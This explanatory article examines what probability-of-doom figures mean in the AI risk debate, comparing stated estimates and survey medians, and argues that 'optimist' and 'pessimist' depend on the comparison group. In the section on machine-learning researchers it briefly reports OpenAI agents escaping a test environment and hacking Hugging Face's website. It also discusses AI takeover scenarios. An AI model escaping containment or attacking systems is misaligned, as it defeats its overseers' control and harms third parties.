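# What "optimist", "pessimist" and "doomer" mean in the debate over AI risk

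## Probabilities of AI catastrophe and the people who state them

A researcher who puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at ten percent sounds hopeful to some people and alarmist to others. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that in certain circles even a 30 percent chance of everyone dying within five years is "not an extreme position".

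Most people first encountered such numbers in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading AI developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him in a post on X that put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than ten percent (reproduced in Shendruk, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, 2026). Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which attributed the panic to a difference in dialect. People in a lab can use "ten percent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside hear odds at which almost nobody would board a plane.

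A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to something. It need not rest on a count of past cases or on a formal model. The volunteer-run site AISafety.info, in *What is "p(doom)"?*, compares it to a hunch about a sports match. Someone who gives a team a 20 percent chance of winning should think it fair to risk one pound to win four by betting on that team, even if the two sides have never met. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. *P(doom)*, short for "probability of doom", is a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Although "doom" sounds inevitable, someone with a p(doom) of 20 percent sees an 80 percent chance that the catastrophe never happens.

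The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is by a sceptic, the programmer Tim Tyler, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that doom sells. The comment was about the end of the world in general, with the Doomsday Clock and Al Gore among its examples. People later narrowed the term to AI. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes it as initially an inside joke among rationalists. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and began warning about the technology. In October 2026 the economics writer Tim Harford called it "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

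### What a bare percentage leaves open

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12 percent in 2025 and put extinction by 2050 at 9 percent or more. One critic of those numbers had a p(doom) of about 60 percent and put extinction by 2050 at 10 percent. Their p(doom) figures differ by a factor of five, but they nearly agree on the narrower question of extinction by 2050. To compare two people's figures, a reader has to know what outcome and date each person has in mind, what they assume about the rest of the world, and whether they have already moved their number towards other people's opinions.

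An estimate can more than double depending only on which outcome it covers. Some people mean only human extinction, while others, as Scribner notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Some count only disasters from AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and others also count deliberate misuse by people.

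Paul Christiano, an inventor of the standard method for training language models on human feedback, had watched people misread numbers he gave on a podcast. In April 2023 he published a breakdown, which Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, sets out in full:

- AI takeover: 22 percent. Of this, 15 points are for AI systems that humans build, and 7 are for smarter systems that those systems go on to build.
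- Most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete: 20 percent. Takeover accounts for 11 points, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, for 9.
- Humanity somehow irreversibly damaging its future within the same ten years: 46 percent. This is the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths without one, and 15 more for other failures, among them a permanent dystopia or mass derangement.

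A journalist could therefore report Christiano's p(doom) as about 20 percent or as nearly 50, and either would be correct. The higher figure is 46 percent, and 26 of those points cover outcomes in which most people are still alive at the end of the ten years. Even these categories don't cover every outcome. One reader replied to Young that a dictatorship lasting a thousand years and then ending is neither a good future nor an irreversibly bad one. Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 the next.

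Dates matter about as much, and they are easily lost. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, which cuts ten years to four. Harford reports on a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. The upper limit is ten times higher for the later date, although the forecasters and the event are the same. The project involves the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made forecasting accountable by tying each prediction to something measurable and checking it at the deadline. This method can't be used to score a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to check it.

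Then there is the matter of what the speaker takes for granted. A person who thinks that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe is in effect multiplying two numbers:

P(doom) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(doom, given that it arrives)

Some estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe factor in the chance that advanced AI is never built, while others assume that it is built. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, gave an estimate of around 20 percent in 2023. His inputs included a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two inputs multiply to a little over 25 percent, so other considerations presumably lowered the total. If Bengio had been asked to assume that human-level AI exists, he might have given a number above 50 percent. Geoffrey Irving,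 formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50 percent in October 2026 on the assumption that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Estimates of p(doom) also depend on assumptions about human effort to prevent catastrophe. Christiano's 15 percent for takeover by AI systems that humans build takes into account that people will try to prevent it. He said his figure would be more like 50 percent with no such effort, though he doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent scenario. Two researchers who agree about the technology could differ threefold in p(doom) because one has more faith in governments and companies.

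### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, has given two estimates of the existential threat from AI. In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, he said he actually thought it was above 50 percent. He explained that he does not usually say so because other people think the risk is lower, and that taking into account the opinions of everybody he knows brings the figure to 10 to 20 percent. Forecasters call the higher number an independent impression and the lower one an all-things-considered credence.

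There is a good reason to adjust an estimate towards those of well-informed colleagues. If they look at the same evidence and reach a lower number, somebody has made a mistake, and it may be the person with the higher one. For example, someone whose own estimate is 50 percent, and who gives it three-tenths of the weight and the rest to a colleague's estimate near zero, ends up at about 15 percent. Hinton has described no formula, but his 10 to 20 percent already takes the sceptics' views into account, so it is a mistake to compare published figures as if each were a separate judgement.

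Sources quote different probabilities from Hinton. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists him at more than 50 percent in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. News outlets tend to give 10 to 20 percent, but for different events. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) gives it as the chance of extinction within three decades, while a 2025 TechSpot article gives it as the chance of AI eventually taking control away from humans. The choice of event can change the probability considerably. By Christiano's estimates, a takeover is about twice as likely as a takeover that soon kills most people.

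Hinton himself treats his figure as a rough guess. He told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Two months later he responded to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had called the figure unscientific. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen. On that reading, it would be a mistake to conclude much from the difference between Hinton's 15 percent and someone else's 8 percent.

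### Ten stated figures

The table below uses quotations from Bengio, Victoria Krakovna, Shane Legg and Dan Hendrycks collected by If Anyone Builds It. Dario Amodei gave his figure to Axios, and Scribner reports Roman Yampolskiy's.

| Person | Year | Figure | Outcome | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | 2024 | Under 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity | None given |
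| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 2026 | Over 10% | Death of all humans | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Thirty years |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | 2023 | About 20% | A "catastrophic" turn | None given |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 2023 | About 20% | Her own death from AI | Before 2100 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | None given |
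| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | 5–50% | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | 46% | Humanity's future irreversibly damaged | Within ten years of powerful AI |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | Over 80% | "Doom", undefined | None given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Reported 2026 | 99.99% | Existential catastrophe | A hundred years |

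Only Hubinger and Hinton here estimate the chance of extinction within a fixed number of years, and their order in the table is probably misleading. If the risk stayed at ten percent per decade, it would compound to 27 percent over three decades, which is above Hinton's range. The risk need not be steady, but Hubinger's estimate may well be gloomier than Hinton's even though the number looks smaller.

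People also change their estimates. Hendrycks said in 2023 that his had been about 20 percent two years earlier. LeCun has lately preferred a comparison to a number, and Scribner quotes him calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Second-hand figures need particular care. Hinton once attributed a figure of 99.999 percent to Yudkowsky, which the book's website rejects as an insane degree of confidence, although Yudkowsky's p(doom) is by most accounts above 95 percent. A table like this also leaves out people who will not name a number, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who have put the risk above zero without saying how far.

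### Four groups in the argument

The *AI safety community* consists of the researchers, forecasters, funders and writers who work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of them, including Hubinger and Krakovna, work at the companies they worry about.

*Machine-learning researchers at large* are the much bigger group who build and study systems that learn from data, and most of them do not work on catastrophe. Their best-known members are a poor guide to what the rest think, so surveys are needed. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won computing's Turing Award for their work on AI, and their estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from under 0.01 percent to over 50 percent.

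*Accelerationists* want AI developed faster and with few restrictions. *Can Humanity Survive AI* describes a largely Silicon Valley group of "AI boosters" who fear AI far less than they fear regulators overreacting, which they say could stifle a world-saving technology and leave the economy stagnant. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, probably the most prominent of them, puts p(doom) at zero.

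*Present-harms critics* think that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI already does. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, has complained that the same people, funded by the billionaires whose companies build AI systems, alternate between selling utopia and selling doom. Shendruk similarly objects that Hubinger's ten percent estimate sounds scientific but has no data behind it, and that it draws attention away from what the industry is doing now.

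## How a ten percent estimate compares in different groups

### The exchange of September 2026

Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a thread on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. According to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but carry on and try to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making AI models more capable. He did not give a probability of human extinction.

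Evan Hubinger put the chance that all humans will die within a decade at more than ten percent. He reposted the thread and wrote that Coxon was correct. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence, which means making such a system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that the company's more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

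"More than ten percent" is a lower bound that someone could truthfully write whether their credence was 11 percent or 60 percent. Neither Fox LA nor Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* cites an earlier figure from Hubinger that would narrow this down. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing for the press and express more fear in private, which is some reason to suspect that the estimates people give publicly are lower than the ones they hold. Hubinger's p(doom) would also include later catastrophes and ones that leave survivors, so it can't be lower than his figure for extinction within ten years and is probably a good deal higher.

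Some reporters changed the estimate. CBS News kept the lower bound in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported it as a flat ten percent, and the article's summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. Scribner wrote of a "non-zero chance", which could also mean one in a million. Axios wrote that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which is Coxon's deadline, not Hubinger's.

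According to Axios, many people described Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. The post came a few weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, counted it in Coxon's favour that he had given up his Anthropic shares, but complained that he had named no dangerous project and produced no documents, which left the public anxious and with nothing to act on.

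The warning was familiar within the AI safety community. Fortune (2026) counted the episode as at least the fifth departure or mass statement over safety from the leading labs since 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of those companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in the week of Coxon's resignation, wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if people build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. Neither he nor Marks gave a lower estimate than Hubinger's.

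Some in the community think that talking in such numbers has dulled people's reactions. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting down the field of AI, and says people lose sight of this once they get used to trading p(doom) figures at parties. The book's own estimates are far above ten percent, but it would still treat ten percent as an emergency.

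Outside the community, several researchers who know the technology well found the figure extreme. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, counted moderate probabilities of mass extinction among "the most extreme views of risk". He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he takes AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure seriously. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the Anthropic researchers' rhetoric deranged and doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) called predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible.

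Lambert thinks that a substantial group of lab employees sincerely agree with Coxon, and that working among such people distorts their judgement. But Axios concluded that it would be reckless not to take lab employees seriously, because they see models that the public has not seen. Either could be right. Answers from larger numbers of people are needed to judge how unusual a ten percent estimate is.

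### People who work on preventing catastrophe

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed the people due to attend. They asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. *Disempowerment* means humanity loses control of its future, whether or not people survive. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to make their answers public. Their median answer was 25 percent and their mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, nine people answered 70 percent or higher, and nobody answered below 5 percent.

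Someone who answered ten percent would have been in the lowest quarter of the group. This is the best current evidence that ten percent is an optimistic estimate among AI safety researchers.

The result doesn't apply directly to Hubinger, though, because the organizers asked about a much broader event. Their question included disempowerment, ran to 2100, and did not mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that ended humanity would count too. Each difference raises the estimates. One respondent put extinction below ten percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous professor on the alignment team of a major AI lab gave a 25 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and an 85 percent chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then.

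The organizers did not ask about extinction separately, but a rough conversion is possible. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety research organization Redwood Research, guesses that if AI takes over, there is about a 25 percent chance of literal human extinction. Treating the whole of the summit's median as AI takeover and applying his ratio gives

25% × 25% ≈ 6%

for extinction, with until 2100 for it to happen. The figure for the next ten years would be lower still.

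Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris puts AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35 percent, and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying that figure by Greenblatt's guess at the chance that takeover leads to extinction gives a little under 9 percent, and the guess allows up to 300 years for the extinction. Someone who sees a one-in-three chance of AI seizing control by the mid-2030s may therefore still think it less likely than Hubinger does that everyone will die within a decade. The arithmetic is crude and the ratio is one researcher's guess, but the result suggests that "more than ten percent" for everyone's death within a decade is in the upper half of estimates even among people who work on preventing it.

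In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of extinction at about one in six, with about ten percentage points of that from AI. His estimates were well known, so ten percent was a familiar number in the community well before Hubinger's post. But Ord's figure covered the rest of the century. Spread evenly over eight decades, it comes to about 1.3 percent per decade. Ord did not claim that the risk is even, and a person who expects superintelligence soon would put most of it early. Two people could therefore both say "ten percent" and differ greatly about the next ten years.

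Critics within the field also objected to the summit's sample. One thought the kind of people invited represent perhaps 30 percent of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another listed groups that the survey might under-represent, including academic machine learning, the movement to pause AI, and the people around Eliezer Yudkowsky. More people from the last two groups would presumably have raised the median and more academics would have lowered it, so it is unclear whether the survey's median was too high or too low.

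### Machine-learning researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers is now three years old. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in similar venues. Most of them do not work on safety. The survey team worded the question about extinction in several ways:

- For human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" caused by future AI advances, with no date, 1,321 people answered. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2.
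- For the same kind of outcome within the next 100 years, the median was again 5 percent and the mean 14.4.

Ten percent is twice the median in both cases but well below the mean. The two averages differ because a minority gave very high answers. If nine researchers answer 5 percent and one answers 90 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 13.5 percent. A journalist can therefore make ten percent sound high by quoting the median or low by quoting the mean. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, and by that measure someone with an estimate of ten percent was more worried than most.

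*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, put at least a ten percent chance on outcomes as serious as human extinction. About half to three-fifths therefore gave a lower estimate, which puts ten percent near the middle of the group. For the wording that produced the 51.4 percent figure, the median was at least ten percent.

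The differences in results between wordings are hard to explain by logic alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 percent of respondents gave at least a ten percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming someone develops AI that can outperform humans at every task. That share is one of the lowest, and probably the bottom of the same range, even though assuming such powerful AI should raise people's estimates. Many respondents had probably never settled on a number before and came up with one on the spot. If so, small differences in phrasing could have changed their answers a lot.

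Non-response could also have skewed the results. Only about one in seven of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and if those who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the results exaggerate the worry in the field. In the most extreme case, where none of the non-respondents would have answered ten percent or more, the share at or above ten percent would fall from between 38 and 51 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. Nothing suggests that the bias was anywhere near this large. Researchers who find the subject silly might skip such a survey, but so might busy researchers, who are probably far more numerous.

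The bigger problem is that the respondents answered almost three years before AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked the website of the AI company Hugging Face, and before an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Researchers do revise their views after such events. The release of ChatGPT, for example, had already changed how AI Impacts' respondents saw progress towards human-level AI. Writers still use the 2023 figures as the standard comparison, but in 2026 those figures are better read as a record of opinion before the hack and the Navier–Stokes result. The median may well be higher now, but a higher figure would need a survey to support it.

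### Forecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Some of its 169 participants were specialists in particular risks, such as AI or pandemics. The others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events in many fields. Both groups debated the same questions with one another and gave estimates. According to Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?*, specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters put it below 1 percent.

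Ten percent is more than three times the specialists' estimate of extinction risk and more than ten times the forecasters', and the difference would be even larger for estimates covering a single decade. But the same specialists gave a 12 percent chance that AI sets off a chain of events that kills at least a tenth of the world's population before 2100. Compared with them, a person who says "ten percent" is a pessimist if they mean extinction, and slightly more optimistic if they mean a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions.

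These figures are typical answers, but individual answers varied enormously. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, 90 percent of the estimates for AI extinction were between roughly one in a million and 37 percent. Hubinger's lower bound would have been high for the tournament, but other participants also gave high estimates.

Newer forecasts are similar. The updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and have them scored. In March 2026, its users' mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 points of that. In the Tetlock project that Harford described, the upper limit for AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 was also 5 percent. Since extinction would include a billion deaths, a forecaster who puts extinction by 2036 above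 ten percent must also put a billion deaths by 2050 above ten percent, more than double the project's limit.

These forecasters' record is a good reason to prefer their judgement on questions like those they have answered before, such as whether a government will fall within the year. On those questions, it usually works to assume that things will go on roughly as they have. That assumption would mislead forecasters if AI is about to change the world abruptly, and no one has a track record on human extinction. Specialists know more about the technology, but their predictions are seldom scored. The groups in the tournament were still far apart after they had argued, so they don't disagree just because they haven't heard each other's arguments.

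### The public

Opinion polls look far more alarming than these figures. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, conducted almost a year before Coxon resigned. Fifty-three percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In ordinary speech, "somewhat likely" suggests a probability well above one in ten. If the answers are taken literally, about half of American adults already had a higher estimate than Hubinger's lower bound.

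That is hard to reconcile with the panic over his post. One explanation is that people who choose "somewhat likely" from a list are expressing unease rather than a probability they would act on. In the same survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and SmarterArticles remarks on how calmly people agree that humanity may be destroyed and then go to work and use the machines. Another explanation is that people were shocked less by the number than by who gave it. Forlini thinks that Hubinger's quick agreement with Coxon made the threat seem graver, and that the Hugging Face attack had just given the public a concrete example of AI going wrong. Both explanations are probably partly true.

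Several pollsters returned to the subject after the September posts:

- Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared on the same day. The first headline has 63 percent who "fear" the end of humanity. The second article has about two-thirds who see at least a moderate risk, and may well describe the same poll.
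- Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll in which most Americans thought that AI could destroy humanity.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.
- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Twenty-five percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

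The pollsters measured how many people are worried, but none of these results gives a median probability, so a ten percent estimate cannot be ranked against them. Anyone who puts the probability above zero can agree that AI "could destroy humanity". A "moderate risk" might mean 2 percent to one person and 30 percent to another. Concern depends on the stakes as well as the odds, so someone who puts the probability at 1 percent could reasonably be very concerned about the survival of the species.

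The polls are more useful for showing who is worried, and about what. Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose people and 33 percent chose the agents, whereas Hubinger's post was about superintelligence that nobody can control. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared answers from 2023 with recent ones. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers in 2023, but concern that AI could end humanity has since risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and barely moved among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent.

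### Ten percent against each group's median

The table compares these results. It also includes the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed with a question adapted from AI Impacts.

| Group and date | Question | Median | Where ten percent lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on Existential Security attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | Below |
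| Audience of a Harvard event on AI risk, results published March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | Between 40% and 60% | Below |
| Machine-learning researchers, autumn 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, no date | 5% | Above (but below the mean of 16.2%) |
| Machine-learning researchers, autumn 2023 | The same within 100 years | 5% | Above (but below the mean of 14.4%) |
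| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | Above |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | AI leading to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% | Slightly below |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Under 1% | Above |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, AI's share | About 3% (derived from a mean) | Above |
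| American adults, October 2025 | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | No number; 53% chose "somewhat" or "very likely" | Cannot be placed |

No row in the table matches Hubinger's event, the death of all humans within ten years, but some comparisons are still possible. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also caused extinction by 2100 and "extinction or disempowerment". A consistent person must therefore give Hubinger's event a probability no higher than the one they give the broader event. If a group's median for the broader event is under ten percent, its median for his event must be too. Hubinger's estimate was therefore above the median for the specialists and the superforecasters in 2022, and above the median for the machine-learning researchers on both AI Impacts questions in the table. These comparisons don't show how far those people have changed their minds since.

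The summit's median of 25 percent for a broad event is compatible with almost any figure for a narrow one, so it can't show that Hubinger is an optimist among his peers. But someone whose entire p(doom) is ten percent, including disempowerment and with no deadline before 2100, is near the bottom of the summit's respondents, though still above the median machine-learning researcher of 2023. Most people who say "ten percent is low in AI safety" probably mean this kind of estimate.

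### Who ends up in each group

Before the event, the Harvard audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent, against 16.2 percent among AI Impacts' respondents, and its median was about ten times theirs. The organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys. But self-selection likely explains a large part of the gap, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about the end of the world.

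Career choice has the same effect. People who think that AI might kill everyone have a reason to go into AI safety, and people who put the risk at one in a thousand will mostly work on something else. This would produce a high median estimate among safety researchers even if working in the field never changed anyone's mind. A high median is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right.

Selection also affects the groups with low medians, so they are not neutral samples either. Someone who found the case for catastrophe convincing in 2015 may have left ordinary machine-learning research to work on safety, and each such departure lowers the average estimate among those who stay. Researchers who think their work might end in disaster also have a reason to quit, as Coxon did, and people who build these systems for a living have a reason not to dwell on the possibility.

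The rival explanation is that safety researchers know the arguments better. They have spent years on them, while *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many other experts have had little exposure to them. If studying the arguments raises people's estimates, the safety researchers' median deserves extra weight, and the 5 percent from 2023 partly reflects unfamiliarity. If selection explains the gap, the safety researchers' median deserves no extra weight. A single survey can't separate the two explanations, because under either one the people who know the arguments best would give the highest numbers.

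Telling them apart requires surveying the same people before and after they meet the arguments. The Harvard organizers surveyed people before and after their event, which is the right kind of design, but their audience began at about 50 percent. A more informative experiment would randomly select machine-learning researchers whose estimate is 5 percent, show them the arguments, and count how many reach 10 percent.

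## "Optimist" and "pessimist" as relative words

In the debate over AI risk, "optimist" and "pessimist" are often relative words, like "tall" and "short", whose use depends on the comparison group. A man who is 1.80 metres tall is tall for a jockey and short for a professional basketball player. Similarly, a ten percent estimate of the chance of catastrophe is higher than most estimates in some groups and lower than most in others, so two people can agree on the number and still disagree about whether the person who gave it is an optimist or a pessimist.

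### How words like "tall" work

Linguists call "tall", "heavy" and "expensive" *gradable adjectives*, because things can be more or less tall, heavy or expensive. In an influential analysis, *Vagueness and Grammar* (2007), the linguist Christopher Kennedy argues that "tall" relates a person to a point on a scale, their height. A speaker who calls someone simply "tall" claims that this height reaches a certain *threshold*. The meaning of "tall" doesn't fix the threshold. Speakers and listeners get it from the context, usually from a *comparison group*, the people or things they have in mind.

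Kennedy's idea is that a tall person stands out from the others in height. Someone a centimetre above average does not, so the threshold for "tall" need not be the group's average. Most people are therefore neither tall nor short. "Taller" also does not imply "tall", since one of two short jockeys can be taller than the other. Likewise, being more optimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, as nearly everyone is, doesn't make someone an optimist.

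Some gradable adjectives have a threshold that hardly moves. If someone puts two short candles of different lengths on a table and asks for "the long one", people know which to pass. If they put out two glasses, one half full and the other a third full, and ask for "the full one", people object that neither is full. Kennedy's explanation is that speakers use the end of a scale as the threshold when there is one, and fullness has a maximum but length does not. The threshold for "wet" is at the bottom of its scale, since a little water is enough to make a towel wet. Probability has a minimum and a maximum too, so a speaker could treat "pessimist" like "long" or like "wet". If "pessimist" works like "wet", anyone with a credence above zero is a pessimist.

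### The rule applied to ten percent

For the reading that resembles "tall", the rule is short. Let *p* be a person's credence in an AI catastrophe and *t* the threshold in some group:

- The person counts as an optimist in that group if *p* < *t*.
- The person counts as a pessimist in that group if *p* > *t*.

Both numbers have to be about the same outcome by the same date. Otherwise, two people who agree about the risk could still give different numbers.

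Suppose three people are talking about a researcher whose credence is ten percent, and each has a different threshold in mind:

- At 0.5 percent, which would suit a group like the superforecasters of 2022, the researcher's credence is twenty times the threshold and the researcher is a pessimist.
- At 5 percent, the median among machine-learning researchers in 2023, it is twice the threshold and the researcher is still a pessimist.
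- At 30 percent, which is close to the typical answer at the Summit on Existential Security, it is a third of the threshold and the researcher is an optimist.

The speaker with the lowest threshold calls the researcher a "pessimist", meaning that the researcher's credence is above 0.5 percent. The speaker with the highest threshold says "optimist", meaning that it is below 30 percent. Both claims are true. The speakers might even share the researcher's credence of ten percent, in which case they disagree only about which people to compare the researcher with.

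People with very different credences can also use the same word, which is probably more misleading. *What is "p(doom)"?* gives this as a reason for using numbers, because "I'm optimistic" may mean a p(doom) below 1 percent to one person and below 20 percent to another. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.3 percent and lives among people who call anyone below 0.5 percent an optimist, while another has a credence of 25 percent and lives among people who set the threshold at 30 percent. Both can truthfully call themselves optimists, and a listener would assume that they agree, even though one thinks catastrophe more than eighty times as likely as the other does.

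Who counts as an optimist depends on how a group's threshold relates to its members' estimates. If the threshold is the median, about half of any group are optimists whatever they believe, and a person at 40 percent would be an optimist in a group with a median of 45. Using the mean instead can change a person's label within the same group. Among the machine-learning researchers of 2023, a person at ten percent is a pessimist by the median and an optimist by the mean. If an optimist has to stand out, as Kennedy's account suggests, neither word should apply to people in the middle. Ten percent would still be low enough to stand out at the summit, where it was in the lowest quarter of answers.

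The threshold between optimist and pessimist also moves over time. A researcher whose estimate of the risk stays at 10 percent while colleagues' estimates rise from 5 to 15 percent will turn from a pessimist into an optimist. An old quotation in which someone calls themselves an optimist is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what their colleagues thought at the time.

Some arguments over the labels involve more than a mix-up of groups. The linguist Chris Barker pointed out in *The Dynamics of Vagueness* (2002) that people can use a sentence like "he is tall" in two ways. Usually the listener learns the man's height, but a listener who can already see him learns what counts as tall around here. Someone who hears a safety researcher call a ten percent risk optimistic, and replies that there is nothing optimistic about it, already knows the number and is objecting to the threshold.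 They think the researcher has come to treat as normal a level of risk that nobody should, and better forecasts would not settle that disagreement.

### Comparing oneself with one's own group

The rule matters more because people usually describe themselves by comparison with a group narrower than the whole of humanity. Psychologists have good evidence for this, and they call the resulting distortion the *reference-group effect*.

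Experts on culture agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, meaning that they put more weight on the group and less on the individual. But when people in both places rated themselves on questionnaires, the expected difference did not appear. In 2002, Steven Heine and colleagues argued that this was because people in each place had been comparing themselves with their own neighbours. When the researchers changed the group that participants compared themselves with, the expected differences grew.

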